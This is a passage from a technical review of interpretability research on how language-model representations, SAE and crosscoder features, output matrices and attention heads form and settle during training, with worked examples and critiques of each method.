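At 20% of training, the average CKA with the final checkpoint was about 0.8 for MLP outputs and 0.7 for attention outputs in Pythia-2.8B, compared with around 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. The difference comes mainly from later layers. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that more of these layers settled early in the larger models, while many layers in the smaller models reached their final state only near the end of training. Similarity to the final checkpoint also rose less steadily in the small models.

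The steadily drifting vector in the earlier example had a cosine similarity of 0.45 to its endpoint a fifth of the way through. For a single unit, linear CKA is the square of the cosine between its centred activations at the two checkpoints, so the same kind of drift would give a score of 0.2. The small models score higher than that, but a falling learning rate would also raise the score expected from drift, because early steps would be larger than later ones. A score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of settling, while 0.8 is harder to explain by drift.

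These results are compatible with the ITDA finding that most layers never settled, because Leask and colleagues tested no model larger than 410M parameters. Nobody has established whether the later layers of Pythia-2.8B would pass their stricter test.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied why small language models sometimes get worse late in training. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, as a fraction of the available dimensions. This fraction was slightly higher in larger models and levelled off early, while in smaller models it kept falling, especially in later layers.

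To relate rank to settling, they classified each layer by whether its CKA with the final checkpoint reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, and by whether its weights ended with an effective rank of at least 95% of the available dimensions. They then correlated these two yes-or-no labels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relationship. From the 70M model to the 2.8B model, the correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.73 for attention weights and from 0.63 to 0.11 for MLP weights.

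The perfect score is limited evidence because Pythia-70M has only six layers. The CKA threshold is also low. Depth could explain much of the relationship, since later layers settle more slowly and, in small models, also lose rank. To test whether higher rank causes layers to settle faster, someone would have to raise the rank during training.

### Neighbourhoods settle before overall shape

CKA on a whole layer mostly reflects the layer's largest directions of variation. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B and found that the arrangement of nearby points can change at different times in training than those directions do. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Both models split text into the same tokens, so their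 activations can be compared token by token.

In Pythia's residual stream, one principal direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance, while in Mamba the variance is spread much more evenly. Attention seems to be responsible for the dominant direction. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, that direction grew stronger after each attention layer and weaker over the Mamba layers that followed.

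The models are much more alike in which inputs lie close together. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the ten nearest neighbours of each token in a sample of 10,000 tokens of text. The overlap was high between layers at similar relative depths, where chance would give only about 0.001. They also computed CKA after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. Similarity was low over general text but high among examples of one relation, such as people and their occupations. The high similarity is a less secure result, because a single relation provides far fewer examples than the general sample, and CKA's chance baseline rises as the number of inputs falls.

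The difference in overall shape appears to have little effect on what the models encode. Linear probes restricted to the same number of dimensions recovered facts about equally well from both models. Removing the largest principal directions also harmed the probes about as much in each, so Pythia's dominant direction held no unusual amount of factual information.

Only Pythia had public checkpoints, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared them with the finished Mamba model. Pythia's neighbourhoods matched Mamba's by step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training. The share of variance in the first principal direction and a measure of how evenly variance spreads over all directions took until about 25% of the way through to match. Effective rank, computed here from activations rather than weights, rose and then fell.

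Pythia may have kept changing locally after step 5,000, since its neighbourhoods could change without becoming more or less similar to Mamba's. The comparison also follows only one training run. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz repeated the global measurements on five samples of text and got almost identical values, which suggests the measurements are precise but doesn't show whether another seed would follow the same path.

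Other work supports the idea that overall geometry keeps developing. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) found that the layers of Pythia-1B had fairly similar geometry early in training and became more distinct after about step 4,000. The spread between layers on one measure of geometric complexity grew from 0.31 to 0.81. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that effective rank in Pythia and OLMo models collapsed rapidly at the start of training, then went through a long expansion. Two checkpoints with similar effective rank may therefore come from different phases, one during the collapse and the other during the expansion.

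### Category structure shrinks and partly returns

A reversal also appears when the variance is divided according to what the model is about to predict. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, did this for the next-to-last layer of 14 language models. He grouped activation vectors by the token that actually came next, so one group contains every position just before "cat". He then sorted these tokens into ten broad categories by clustering their average activations. The total variation splits exactly into three parts:

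total = Σ n_c σ_c² + Σ n_c ‖μ_c − m_k‖² + Σ N_k ‖m_k − μ‖²

Here n_c is the number of positions before token c, and μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the activations at those positions. The category containing c has N_k positions and mean activation m_k, and μ is the overall mean. The first part is the variation between contexts that lead to the same token, the second is the variation between tokens in a category, and the third is the variation between categories. Dividing each part by the total gives its share.

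Suppose a layer has one unit, with activations of −1 and 5 before "cat", −3 and 3 before "dog", −3 and 3 before "ran", and −5 and 1 before "sat". The token means are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the noun and verb means are 1 and −1. The variance is 11, of which context contributes 9, token identity 1 and category 1, giving shares of 82%, 9% and 9%. These shares are close to those for Pythia-70M.

Across 13 of the 14 finished models, context accounted for 79–91% of the variance, token identity for 4–13% and category for 4–12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the category share was 28%. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, but the category share changed a great deal during training:

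| Stage | Pythia: tokens seen | Pythia: category share | OLMo-2-1B: tokens seen | OLMo-2-1B: category share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | about 0.03 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Early high point | 0.1–1.1 billion | 0.15–0.21 | about 1 billion | 0.201 |
| Later low point | 8–67 billion | 0.057–0.065 | 21 billion | 0.083 |
| Partial recovery | up to 300 billion | 1.5–1.8 times the low point in four of six sizes | 1.3 trillion | 0.124 |
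| End of main training | 300 billion | 0.046–0.114 across sizes | 4 trillion | 0.108 |

In Pythia, the rise began abruptly between steps 32 and 64. Validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training, kept improving while the category share fell and then recovered. In the 160M model, for example, the share rose from 0.065 at step 4,000 to 0.114 at the end. The 6.9B model recovered only slightly, and the 1B model's share declined overall after its early peak. With one run per size, we can't tell whether the 1B model is unusual because of its size or its seed.

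The category share can fall without the categories moving closer together. In the one-unit example, if the context variation doubled from 3 to 6 on either side of each token's mean and the category means stayed the same, the share would fall from 9% to under 3%.

The late recovery could partly be an artefact of the method. Abrahao defined the categories from the final checkpoint, so they should suit late checkpoints better than middle ones. However, OLMo-2 showed the same fall and recovery when he used parts of speech instead, with the share peaking at 0.128, falling to 0.050 and recovering to 0.084. He had also fixed four criteria before analysing the trained OLMo-2 checkpoints, and the results met three. They missed the fourth because the spread within clusters relative to the distance between them changed in the expected direction, but by a factor of 1.21 rather than the required 1.3.

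He left out Pythia-2.8B because a loading error meant that all eight of its checkpoints contained the final weights. He noticed the error because the curve was perfectly flat. A measure that had settled before the first checkpoint would produce the same curve, so it is worth checking that the weights differ between checkpoints before concluding that a network has stopped changing.

### Why the variance does not disappear

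In image classifiers trained well beyond the point of fitting their training data, the activations for each class tend to shrink towards a single point. This is called neural collapse. In language models, activations vary widely within groups, and some researchers have treated this as incomplete neural collapse. Abrahao argues instead that the model needs this variation to choose between tokens in context.

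A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the activation vector with a vector for that token. To prefer "he" in one context and "she" in another, its activations have to differ between those contexts. For a category with two tokens, he proves that

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

where D is the spread of the category's activations, q is the average probability of the first token given that one of the two comes next, and I is the amount of information the context provides about which it will be. R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If context matters to the choice, I is above zero, and so D must be too. The general case with more tokens remains a conjecture.

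The bound explains why the variation within categories cannot vanish, but it does not predict that the category share will recover. Abrahao suggests that categories remain useful for prediction, so training would tend to preserve them, but he did not test this by intervening in training.

In experiments on artificial languages, however, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that networks first grouped contexts by meaning, then arranged them by the token that came next, and did not return to the earlier arrangement. This shift was strongest near the output, while grouping by meaning could persist in earlier and middle layers. Abrahao's main measurements come from a single layer near the output, so the recovery he found may not occur throughout the network.

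## How individual features and attention heads form and settle

A layer's overall geometry can stay stable while individual features in it appear and disappear. To follow one feature through training, researchers need a way to decide whether a feature at step 10,000 is the same one the network had at step 1,000. The two common methods both build on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a dictionary of features.

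An SAE has an encoder, which gives every feature a score for the current token, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature. A common type, the TopK SAE, keeps the k features with the highest scores, multiplies each one's direction by its score and adds up the results. A feature can therefore change both in which tokens activate it and in its direction.

### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

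The simplest approach is to train a new SAE at every checkpoint. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, ran the same 20,000 tokens through each pair of successive checkpoints and matched the two SAEs' features by correlation, as in unit matching. They kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature as born if it was at the later checkpoint and dead if it was at the earlier one.

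A correlation of 0.5 is a loose standard, since one feature's activations then account for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that two features can be each other's best available match without being the same feature.

The larger problem is that two SAEs trained on identical activations learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across SAE seeds. Comparing separately trained SAEs from two checkpoints would therefore make features seem to appear and disappear even if the network had not changed.

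Some of these false changes matter less than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports that the features that recur across SAE seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The rest mostly respond to rare surface patterns and have little effect individually, but together they reflect low-dimensional structure that does recur. When a feature seems to die, the second SAE may only have divided that same structure into different features.

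The TopK rule adds further instability because some features sit just below the cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that removing a single feature from one layer changed the set of selected features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A slight drift between checkpoints could likewise switch features on or off at many tokens and lower their correlation.

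*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this by starting each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Features then keep their positions in the dictionary, although the SAE may also be slow to drop old ones.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. For an input x,

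f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + bₜ

Here aₜ(x) is the layer's activation at checkpoint t, âₜ(x) is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and σ sets most features to zero. Eₜ and Dₜ are the encoder and decoder for checkpoint t, and b and bₜ are constants. Each feature has one activation shared by all checkpoints, so features don't need to be matched between checkpoints. Each feature also has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, and the length of that vector, the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

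However, a crosscoder can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the usual training penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's contribution. Suppose a feature contributes an amount s to a checkpoint's activation on one input, and the crosscoder reconstructs that contribution as u. The relevant part of the loss is

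(s − u)² + λu

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is lowest at u = s − λ/2, or at u = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a contribution that doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 over four checkpoints gives reconstructions of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. A feature that was there all along, growing steadily, looks as if it switched on at the third checkpoint.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which a feature seems absent from one model because the crosscoder reconstructs the same content there from a combination of other features. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version, both problems affected many of the 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Both nearly disappeared with BatchTopK, a method that keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs instead of penalizing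 their size. Minder and colleagues compared finished models, so it is unknown how badly these problems distort comparisons between checkpoints.

A crosscoder can also miss a change in what a feature responds to. All the checkpoints share one activation per feature, so such a change can only show up as one feature fading while another grows.

### Most features appear around step 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints that included all 20 from before step 10,000. The penalty they used levels off for large contributions, which should reduce shrinkage.

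Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps. In Pythia-160M, most features in this second group stayed above a minimum decoder norm for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) fall at or after step 1,000, a typical feature in this group lasted for nearly all of the remaining training.

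The decoder directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A feature's direction after that point was nearly at right angles to its direction before. It then rotated slowly, and the final direction still resembled the one just after the change.

Simple features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which detect a repeated token and help predict whatever followed it the first time, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend is weaker for features in general. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M, and the correlation between the ratings and the time of peak strength was only 0.31.

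### Fifty features that persist

Stecher and colleagues make the stronger claim that a small core of features forms almost at once and supports much of what comes later. They trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They called a feature persistent if it remained matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0.

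They then removed the persistent features from all four layers at once and measured how much the loss rose above its value with the full SAE reconstructions. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of broad features that had not persisted, and of narrow features. A feature is broad if its active tokens largely cover those of at least ten other features, and narrow if they cover those of none. Losses are in nats, units based on the natural logarithm, with 95% intervals in brackets.

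| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 51 | 49 |
| Present by step 1,000 | 37 (73%) | 29 (59%) |
| Loss from removing persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Loss from removing broad, non-persistent features | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Loss from removing narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

At 160M, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent broad features overlap a good deal, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weak. At 410M, removing persistent features clearly does more harm. But the controls there are in the opposite order, with removal of narrow features doing more harm than removal of broad ones that did not persist. Something other than breadth and persistence must affect how much harm removing a feature does.

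Stecher and colleagues also split the 51 persistent features of Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 least interpretable features, which respond largely to text such as undecodable characters and fragments of Chinese, raised the loss by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which include markers of discourse and word endings, raised it by 0.001 nats. Among these features, the model's performance depends mostly on those that a person would not recognize as concepts.

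The evidence for early formation is weaker than the percentages suggest, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot reach four checkpoints, however stable it is. Requiring features to persist through all six checkpoints doesn't add evidence, since the first checkpoint is step 1,000 and any such feature must be present by then. Stecher and colleagues nonetheless cite the 37 features that meet this stricter definition as strengthening their result.

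They also report that features form about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The early rate comes from a single interval, step 0 to step 1,000, because they used none of the ten Pythia checkpoints in between. Their published counts include a new feature once for every token that activates it. From the first interval to the second, these counts fall by a factor of about 8 at 160M and 5 at 410M. The second interval is nine times as long, so the rate per step falls by factors of about 75 and 44. If noise in the SAEs made the same number of features falsely appear new in every comparison, the rate would fall ninefold without any change in the network. The drop in the counts is therefore better evidence of an early burst of new features, which the crosscoder results also support.

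SAE noise is a serious concern because Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on only 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64). At 160M, the dictionary had about 49,000 features, whereas Li trained smaller dictionaries, of 16,384 features, on about 200 million activations. Stecher and colleagues reduced the concern by counting only features active on at least 0.5% of tokens, which excludes the rare ones that vary most between SAEs. They also repeated the analysis with other seeds and with a larger training budget, and the gap between persistent and non-persistent broad features reappeared every time at 410M. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12% across seeds, but similar counts don't show that the same features came back.

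One of their results is hard to reconcile with the rest. They report that 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M survived to the end. There were 3,198 active features at that step, so over 340 from that quarter alone survived, yet they count only 37 features as persistent from step 1,000. Their appendix mentions further criteria for persistence, such as breadth, which may account for some of the difference.

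### What a feature responds to, and its direction

The persistent features' activity across tokens at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their activity at the end of training. Their directions, however, were still close to random relative to the final ones and changed slowly over the rest of training. Restoring the features' step 1,000 directions in the final model raised the loss by 0.96 nats at 160M and 0.61 at 410M, slightly more than removing the features did.

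Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction. Their method is biased toward this result because it counts a feature as persistent only if its activity correlates from one checkpoint to the next, however much its direction changes. A feature that kept its direction but changed what it responded to would have been counted as one feature disappearing and another forming. Crosscoders have the same bias because they hold each feature's activity constant across checkpoints. A fair test would also match features by direction and measure how much their activity changed.

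Activity at step 1,000 helps predict which features will persist. Given one feature that persisted and one that didn't, a simple classifier ranked the persisting one higher about 80% of the time in both models. But the classifier is not very useful for picking out individual features. In Pythia-160M, only 4 of its top 37 choices were among the 37 that persisted.

One layer of Pythia-160M, the last, had no persistent features. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its number of active features fell from 612 to 39, and training the SAE on ten times as much data did not restore them. The effective rank of the activations, which does not depend on any SAE, fell from 84 to 28 over the same period and to 13 by the end of training, so the layer itself changed, even if the SAE described it badly. Depth alone does not explain the collapse, because the last layer of Pythia-410M did not collapse.

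### From word fragments to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied which features matter for making a verb agree with its subject. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided the size of the feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effect sizes across the checkpoints. A result of (0, 0, 1), for example, means that a feature affects agreement only at the last of three checkpoints.

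In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion (about step 2,000). The important features at 1 billion tokens included detectors for fragments such as "-ans" and for single words such as "woman". By 4 billion tokens, there were features for plural nouns that describe people. Features specific to the final checkpoint included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, although accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, many early features worked in only one language, while later ones covered several. By the end of training, languages shared more of their top features for number agreement, especially languages written in Latin script, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

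These descriptions depend on people's interpretations of each checkpoint's ten most important features. Bayazit and colleagues also trained their crosscoders with the proportional penalty that causes complete shrinkage. A feature affects a checkpoint's output only through its decoder direction there, so if the penalty shrinks that direction to zero, the feature's estimated effect is zero too. Some features that seem specific to one checkpoint could therefore be artefacts.

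### The output matrix also has to learn

A language model scores each possible next token using the rows of its output matrix, also called the unembedding or readout. These rows also change during training, so a model could represent something internally before it can express it in its output.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear probe on the last activations could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model still chose between verb forms at chance. Bayazit and colleagues measured the effects of features on the model's output, so at their earliest checkpoints they may have missed features that were present but did not yet affect it.

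He and colleagues tracked the matrix itself by fitting a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints, which requires only the weights and covers the whole vocabulary. They calculated six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the decoder directions rotated, and combined them into a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen together. For a null baseline, they shifted each measure in time by a different amount, which kept its shape but broke its alignment with the others.

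| Model | Period of greatest reorganization | Share of training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-1B | steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | steps 9,000 to 28,000 | 1–3% | 0.12 |

The OLMo-2-7B result does not exceed the null baseline, so the evidence for a distinct period of reorganization comes only from Pythia. The period found in Pythia is robust to the choice of dictionary, since 20 of 21 dictionaries gave the same period and the other gave the one next to it. In Pythia-160M, word categories such as animals also became recognizable in the rows at about this time. By step 1,000, a probe could identify all 35 categories tested, and most of the improvement came after step 128.

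The results for individual features of the matrix are less certain. In Pythia-1B, 24% of them peaked early and then faded, but the share fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. The early features may be real, but finding them depends on including a few checkpoints close to the random starting weights.

The learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, during the reorganization, which could have caused the peak. To test this, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models. Halving the time over which the learning rate rose did not change when the typical feature peaked. Raising the learning rate of the output matrix alone from a quarter of normal to normal, and then to four times normal, moved the typical peak from step 128 to 64 and then 32. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting was run only once, and the output matrix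 holds 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Still, this experiment tested what causes the timing, which the other feature studies did not.

### Attention heads and the volume of low-loss weights

Attention heads are easier to track than features because a head keeps its place in the network throughout training. How much a head has learned is harder to measure. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures this by estimating how precisely the head's weights have to be set.

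Take all the weights near a solution w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of that region. The local learning coefficient is

λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε approaches 0

Halving the tolerance ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2 to the power λ. With a single weight w and loss w², the region has length 2√ε, so halving ε divides the length by √2 and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. For two weights, the loss u² + w² gives λ = 1, but (u + w)² gives only 1/2, because u can rise and w fall by the same amount without changing the loss. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings of the weights work equally well.

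This definition also avoids the rescaling problem that affects weight norms, because rescaling the layers multiplies V(ε) and V(ε/2) by the same factor and leaves λ unchanged.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. The usual estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(average loss nearby − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low-loss weights. To find the average, researchers take noisy training steps around w*, with a pull back towards it. The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training and often untrue at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore do not guarantee the values, but they expect the ordering of heads to be right. The pull towards w* also depends on the scale of the weights, so the estimate loses some of the definition's protection against rescaling.

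Wang and colleagues' refined version of the coefficient varies the weights of one head and keeps the rest of the network fixed. They applied it to small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. The heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged during training. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many common token sequences ended with higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule.

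Researchers can also measure the loss on different data to see what a head has specialized in. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would matter more for patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the examples where the model's performance dropped most did involve more punctuation and syntax for that head than for the other.

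The method also showed that some heads changed roles during training. Partway through, the first-layer heads that had memorized sequences began to lose information about the simplest ones. One of them handled a different set of sequences at step 8,500 than at step 50,000, when it helped match closing brackets and quotation marks. To test whether the two layers had begun to work together, Wang and colleagues disrupted only the signal from these first-layer heads to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. Their detailed account covers the heads of only one trained model, so it doesn't establish whether heads take on the same roles in other runs.

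## Whether internal structure settles before or after the loss

A loss in nats and a similarity score between 0 and 1 have no common unit, so asking which settles first requires putting them on the same scale. One way is to compute the fraction of its total change that each has completed by step n:

F(n) = (m(n) − m(0)) / (m∞ − m(0))

Here m(n) is the measure at step n, m(0) is its value in the untrained network and m∞ is its limiting value. The same formula works for the loss, where the limit is the loss this model would approach under this recipe. With a tolerance of 1%, a quantity settles at the first checkpoint after which F stays between 0.99 and 1.01.

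The units used to measure the loss still affect whether it appears to settle before or after the internal structure. Suppose a language model's loss starts at 10.8 and approaches 3. When the loss reaches 5, it has completed 74% of its fall. At the same checkpoint, perplexity has completed 99.7% of its fall, from about 50,000 to 148 on its way to 20.

The formula also needs a limit, and using the final checkpoint in its place makes both curves end at 1 whether or not the quantities have settled. None of the experiments below reports F for both quantities. Most date the two events separately or compare plots by eye, so how far one leads or lags the other is often uncertain.

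### Why structure can lag

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so close to it the loss rises with the square of the distance:

excess loss ≈ ½ Σ hᵢ dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance from the minimum in direction i, and hᵢ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward in that direction. If all the distances shrink in proportion, halving them quarters the excess loss. So if excess loss falls as n^−E, the distance falls as n^−(E/2), and so does any structural measure that is linear in the distance. With E = 1, a hundredfold increase in steps cuts the excess loss to 1% but the distance only to 10%. Cutting the distance to 1% takes a ten-thousandfold increase. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) uses a toy model of how belief representations develop, in which the squared distance to a limiting representation follows a similar power law.

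Some measures, such as linear CKA with the final checkpoint, don't have this particular lag. CKA can't exceed 1, so a small displacement changes it only in proportion to the displacement squared, as it does the loss. Angles and plain distances don't have this property.

Unequal curvature can cause a much longer lag. For example, a network might have two weights, each starting at distance 1 from its best value, with curvature 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Under gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, the distances at time t are e^−t and e^−0.01t. The excess loss starts at ½(1 + 0.01) = 0.505. At t = 5 the two distances are 0.007 and 0.95, so the excess loss is 0.0045, about 1% of its starting value. But the total distance has only fallen from 1.41 to 0.95, so 67% of it remains, nearly all in the direction that barely affects the loss.

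The table gives the time at which each quantity falls to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Quantity | 10% left | 1% left | 0.5% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss | 1.2 | 3.6 | 34 |
| Distance in the steep direction | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Total distance | 196 | 426 | 495 |

Total distance settles after the loss at every tolerance. Distance in the steep direction settles after the loss at tolerances of 10% and 1% but before it at 0.5%, because by then the shallow direction accounts for almost all the remaining loss. Changing only the tolerance can therefore change which settles first.

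In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) found useful structure developing while the loss was flat or rising. A fixed "teacher" network labeled the data and a "student" network learned to reproduce the labels, so the input directions that mattered were known. Kumar trained the student with a version of the Muon optimizer whose steps do not shrink as the gradient does, so the student overshot and its loss alternated between two levels for thousands of steps. In all 33 configurations, the directions that the student's output depended on most were already aligned with the teacher's during this period or were still moving towards them.

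To test whether this helped, Kumar kept only the student's most important directions and refitted its output layer. In six configurations, this reduced the training loss by a factor of 5 to 11. The loss can therefore flatten out before it is as low as it can get. In simpler linear versions of the problem, the step size caused the plateau, and ordinary gradient descent reached zero loss. The experiments used the whole dataset at every step and did not use momentum, which averages recent gradients and is common in practice. In deeper students, the momentum settings Kumar tried disrupted the effect, so it may be rare in ordinary training.

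### Why structure can lead

A measure dominated by a layer's largest directions of variation can stop changing while finer changes still lower the loss. Suppose a finished layer encodes 101 unrelated properties of its input, one per unit. One property has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1 each. Partway through training, the layer encodes only the first. Its linear CKA with the finished layer is then

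100² / (100 · √(100² + 100 · 1²)) = 0.995

If each property lowers the loss by the same amount, 99% of the improvement is still to come.

Those numbers are extreme, but networks may well learn prominent features first. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) derives this for a toy model. In that model, the features already learned by the middle of training contribute almost nothing to the loss at that point, and most of the loss comes from the long tail of features not yet learned.

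Internal structure can also settle before the loss falls because the rest of the network doesn't use it yet. Kumar proves this for an idealized, infinitely wide student whose output weights are small and fixed. Under certain conditions, the student's main directions match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its initial value, and the loss drops only later. In a similar case, the number-agreement probe that He and colleagues applied to Pythia-6.9B succeeded before the model could choose the right verb form.

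### Maps that form early

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small six-layer transformers to answer geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The questions identify each city by a random number. The models never see coordinates, but on six of the seven tasks a linear probe could recover them accurately from the activations.

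In a model trained on angles, the representations of nearby cities began to cluster while the loss was on a plateau, and they formed a map-like arrangement as the loss dropped. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains, rose slightly before the model's accuracy did. Park reports that representations were essentially fixed after about 49,000 of 328,000 training steps (15%), while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. The learning rate schedule is unlikely to explain why the map stopped changing, because the rate decreased linearly and, if it ended at zero, was still about 85% of its peak at that point.

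The evidence that the layout stopped changing is weaker. Park judged this from plots of the first principal components at six checkpoints, for three of the tasks. Such plots could miss fine changes that still lower the loss. R² could miss them too, since even a value of 0.99 leaves a typical error of a tenth of the cities' spread. The safe conclusion is that the large-scale layout settled early. It is unclear how long before the loss it settled, because Park doesn't report what fraction of the loss reduction came after the 15% mark and notes that the freezing seemed to follow the initial drop in loss.

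*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) gives some evidence that early structure helps later learning. It tracked how far each layer's weights were from their final values as a three-layer transformer learned to predict the output of a pseudorandom number generator. The token embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token, became usable first, and then the deeper layers changed faster. When training started from a model that had already learned a smaller generator, the embeddings became usable almost immediately and the period of little progress was shorter. The other layers also came from the earlier model, so the embeddings may not be the only cause of the faster learning.

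### Grokking

Park compares the early rise in the probe's score to grokking, the best-known case of internal change preceding behaviour. In a typical experiment, a small network trains repeatedly on a limited set of problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. It soon gets those problems right, but its accuracy on new ones stays low until much later, when it rises sharply. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the structure behind the general solution had been growing gradually before this rise.

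In grokking, the internal structure for the general solution is completed after the training loss is already low but before the loss on new problems falls. Whether structure settles before or after the loss therefore depends on which loss is used. Language-model pretraining usually repeats data much less, which keeps the two losses closer together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, cautions that grokking experiments also differ from pretraining in dataset size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), and that nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over. The survey does point to similar sequences elsewhere. In one, attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual learning, and performance then improved rapidly. In another, attention patterns that follow syntax formed before a model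 improved on a grammar benchmark, but at the same time as a sharp drop in the loss.

### Neurons that keep changing

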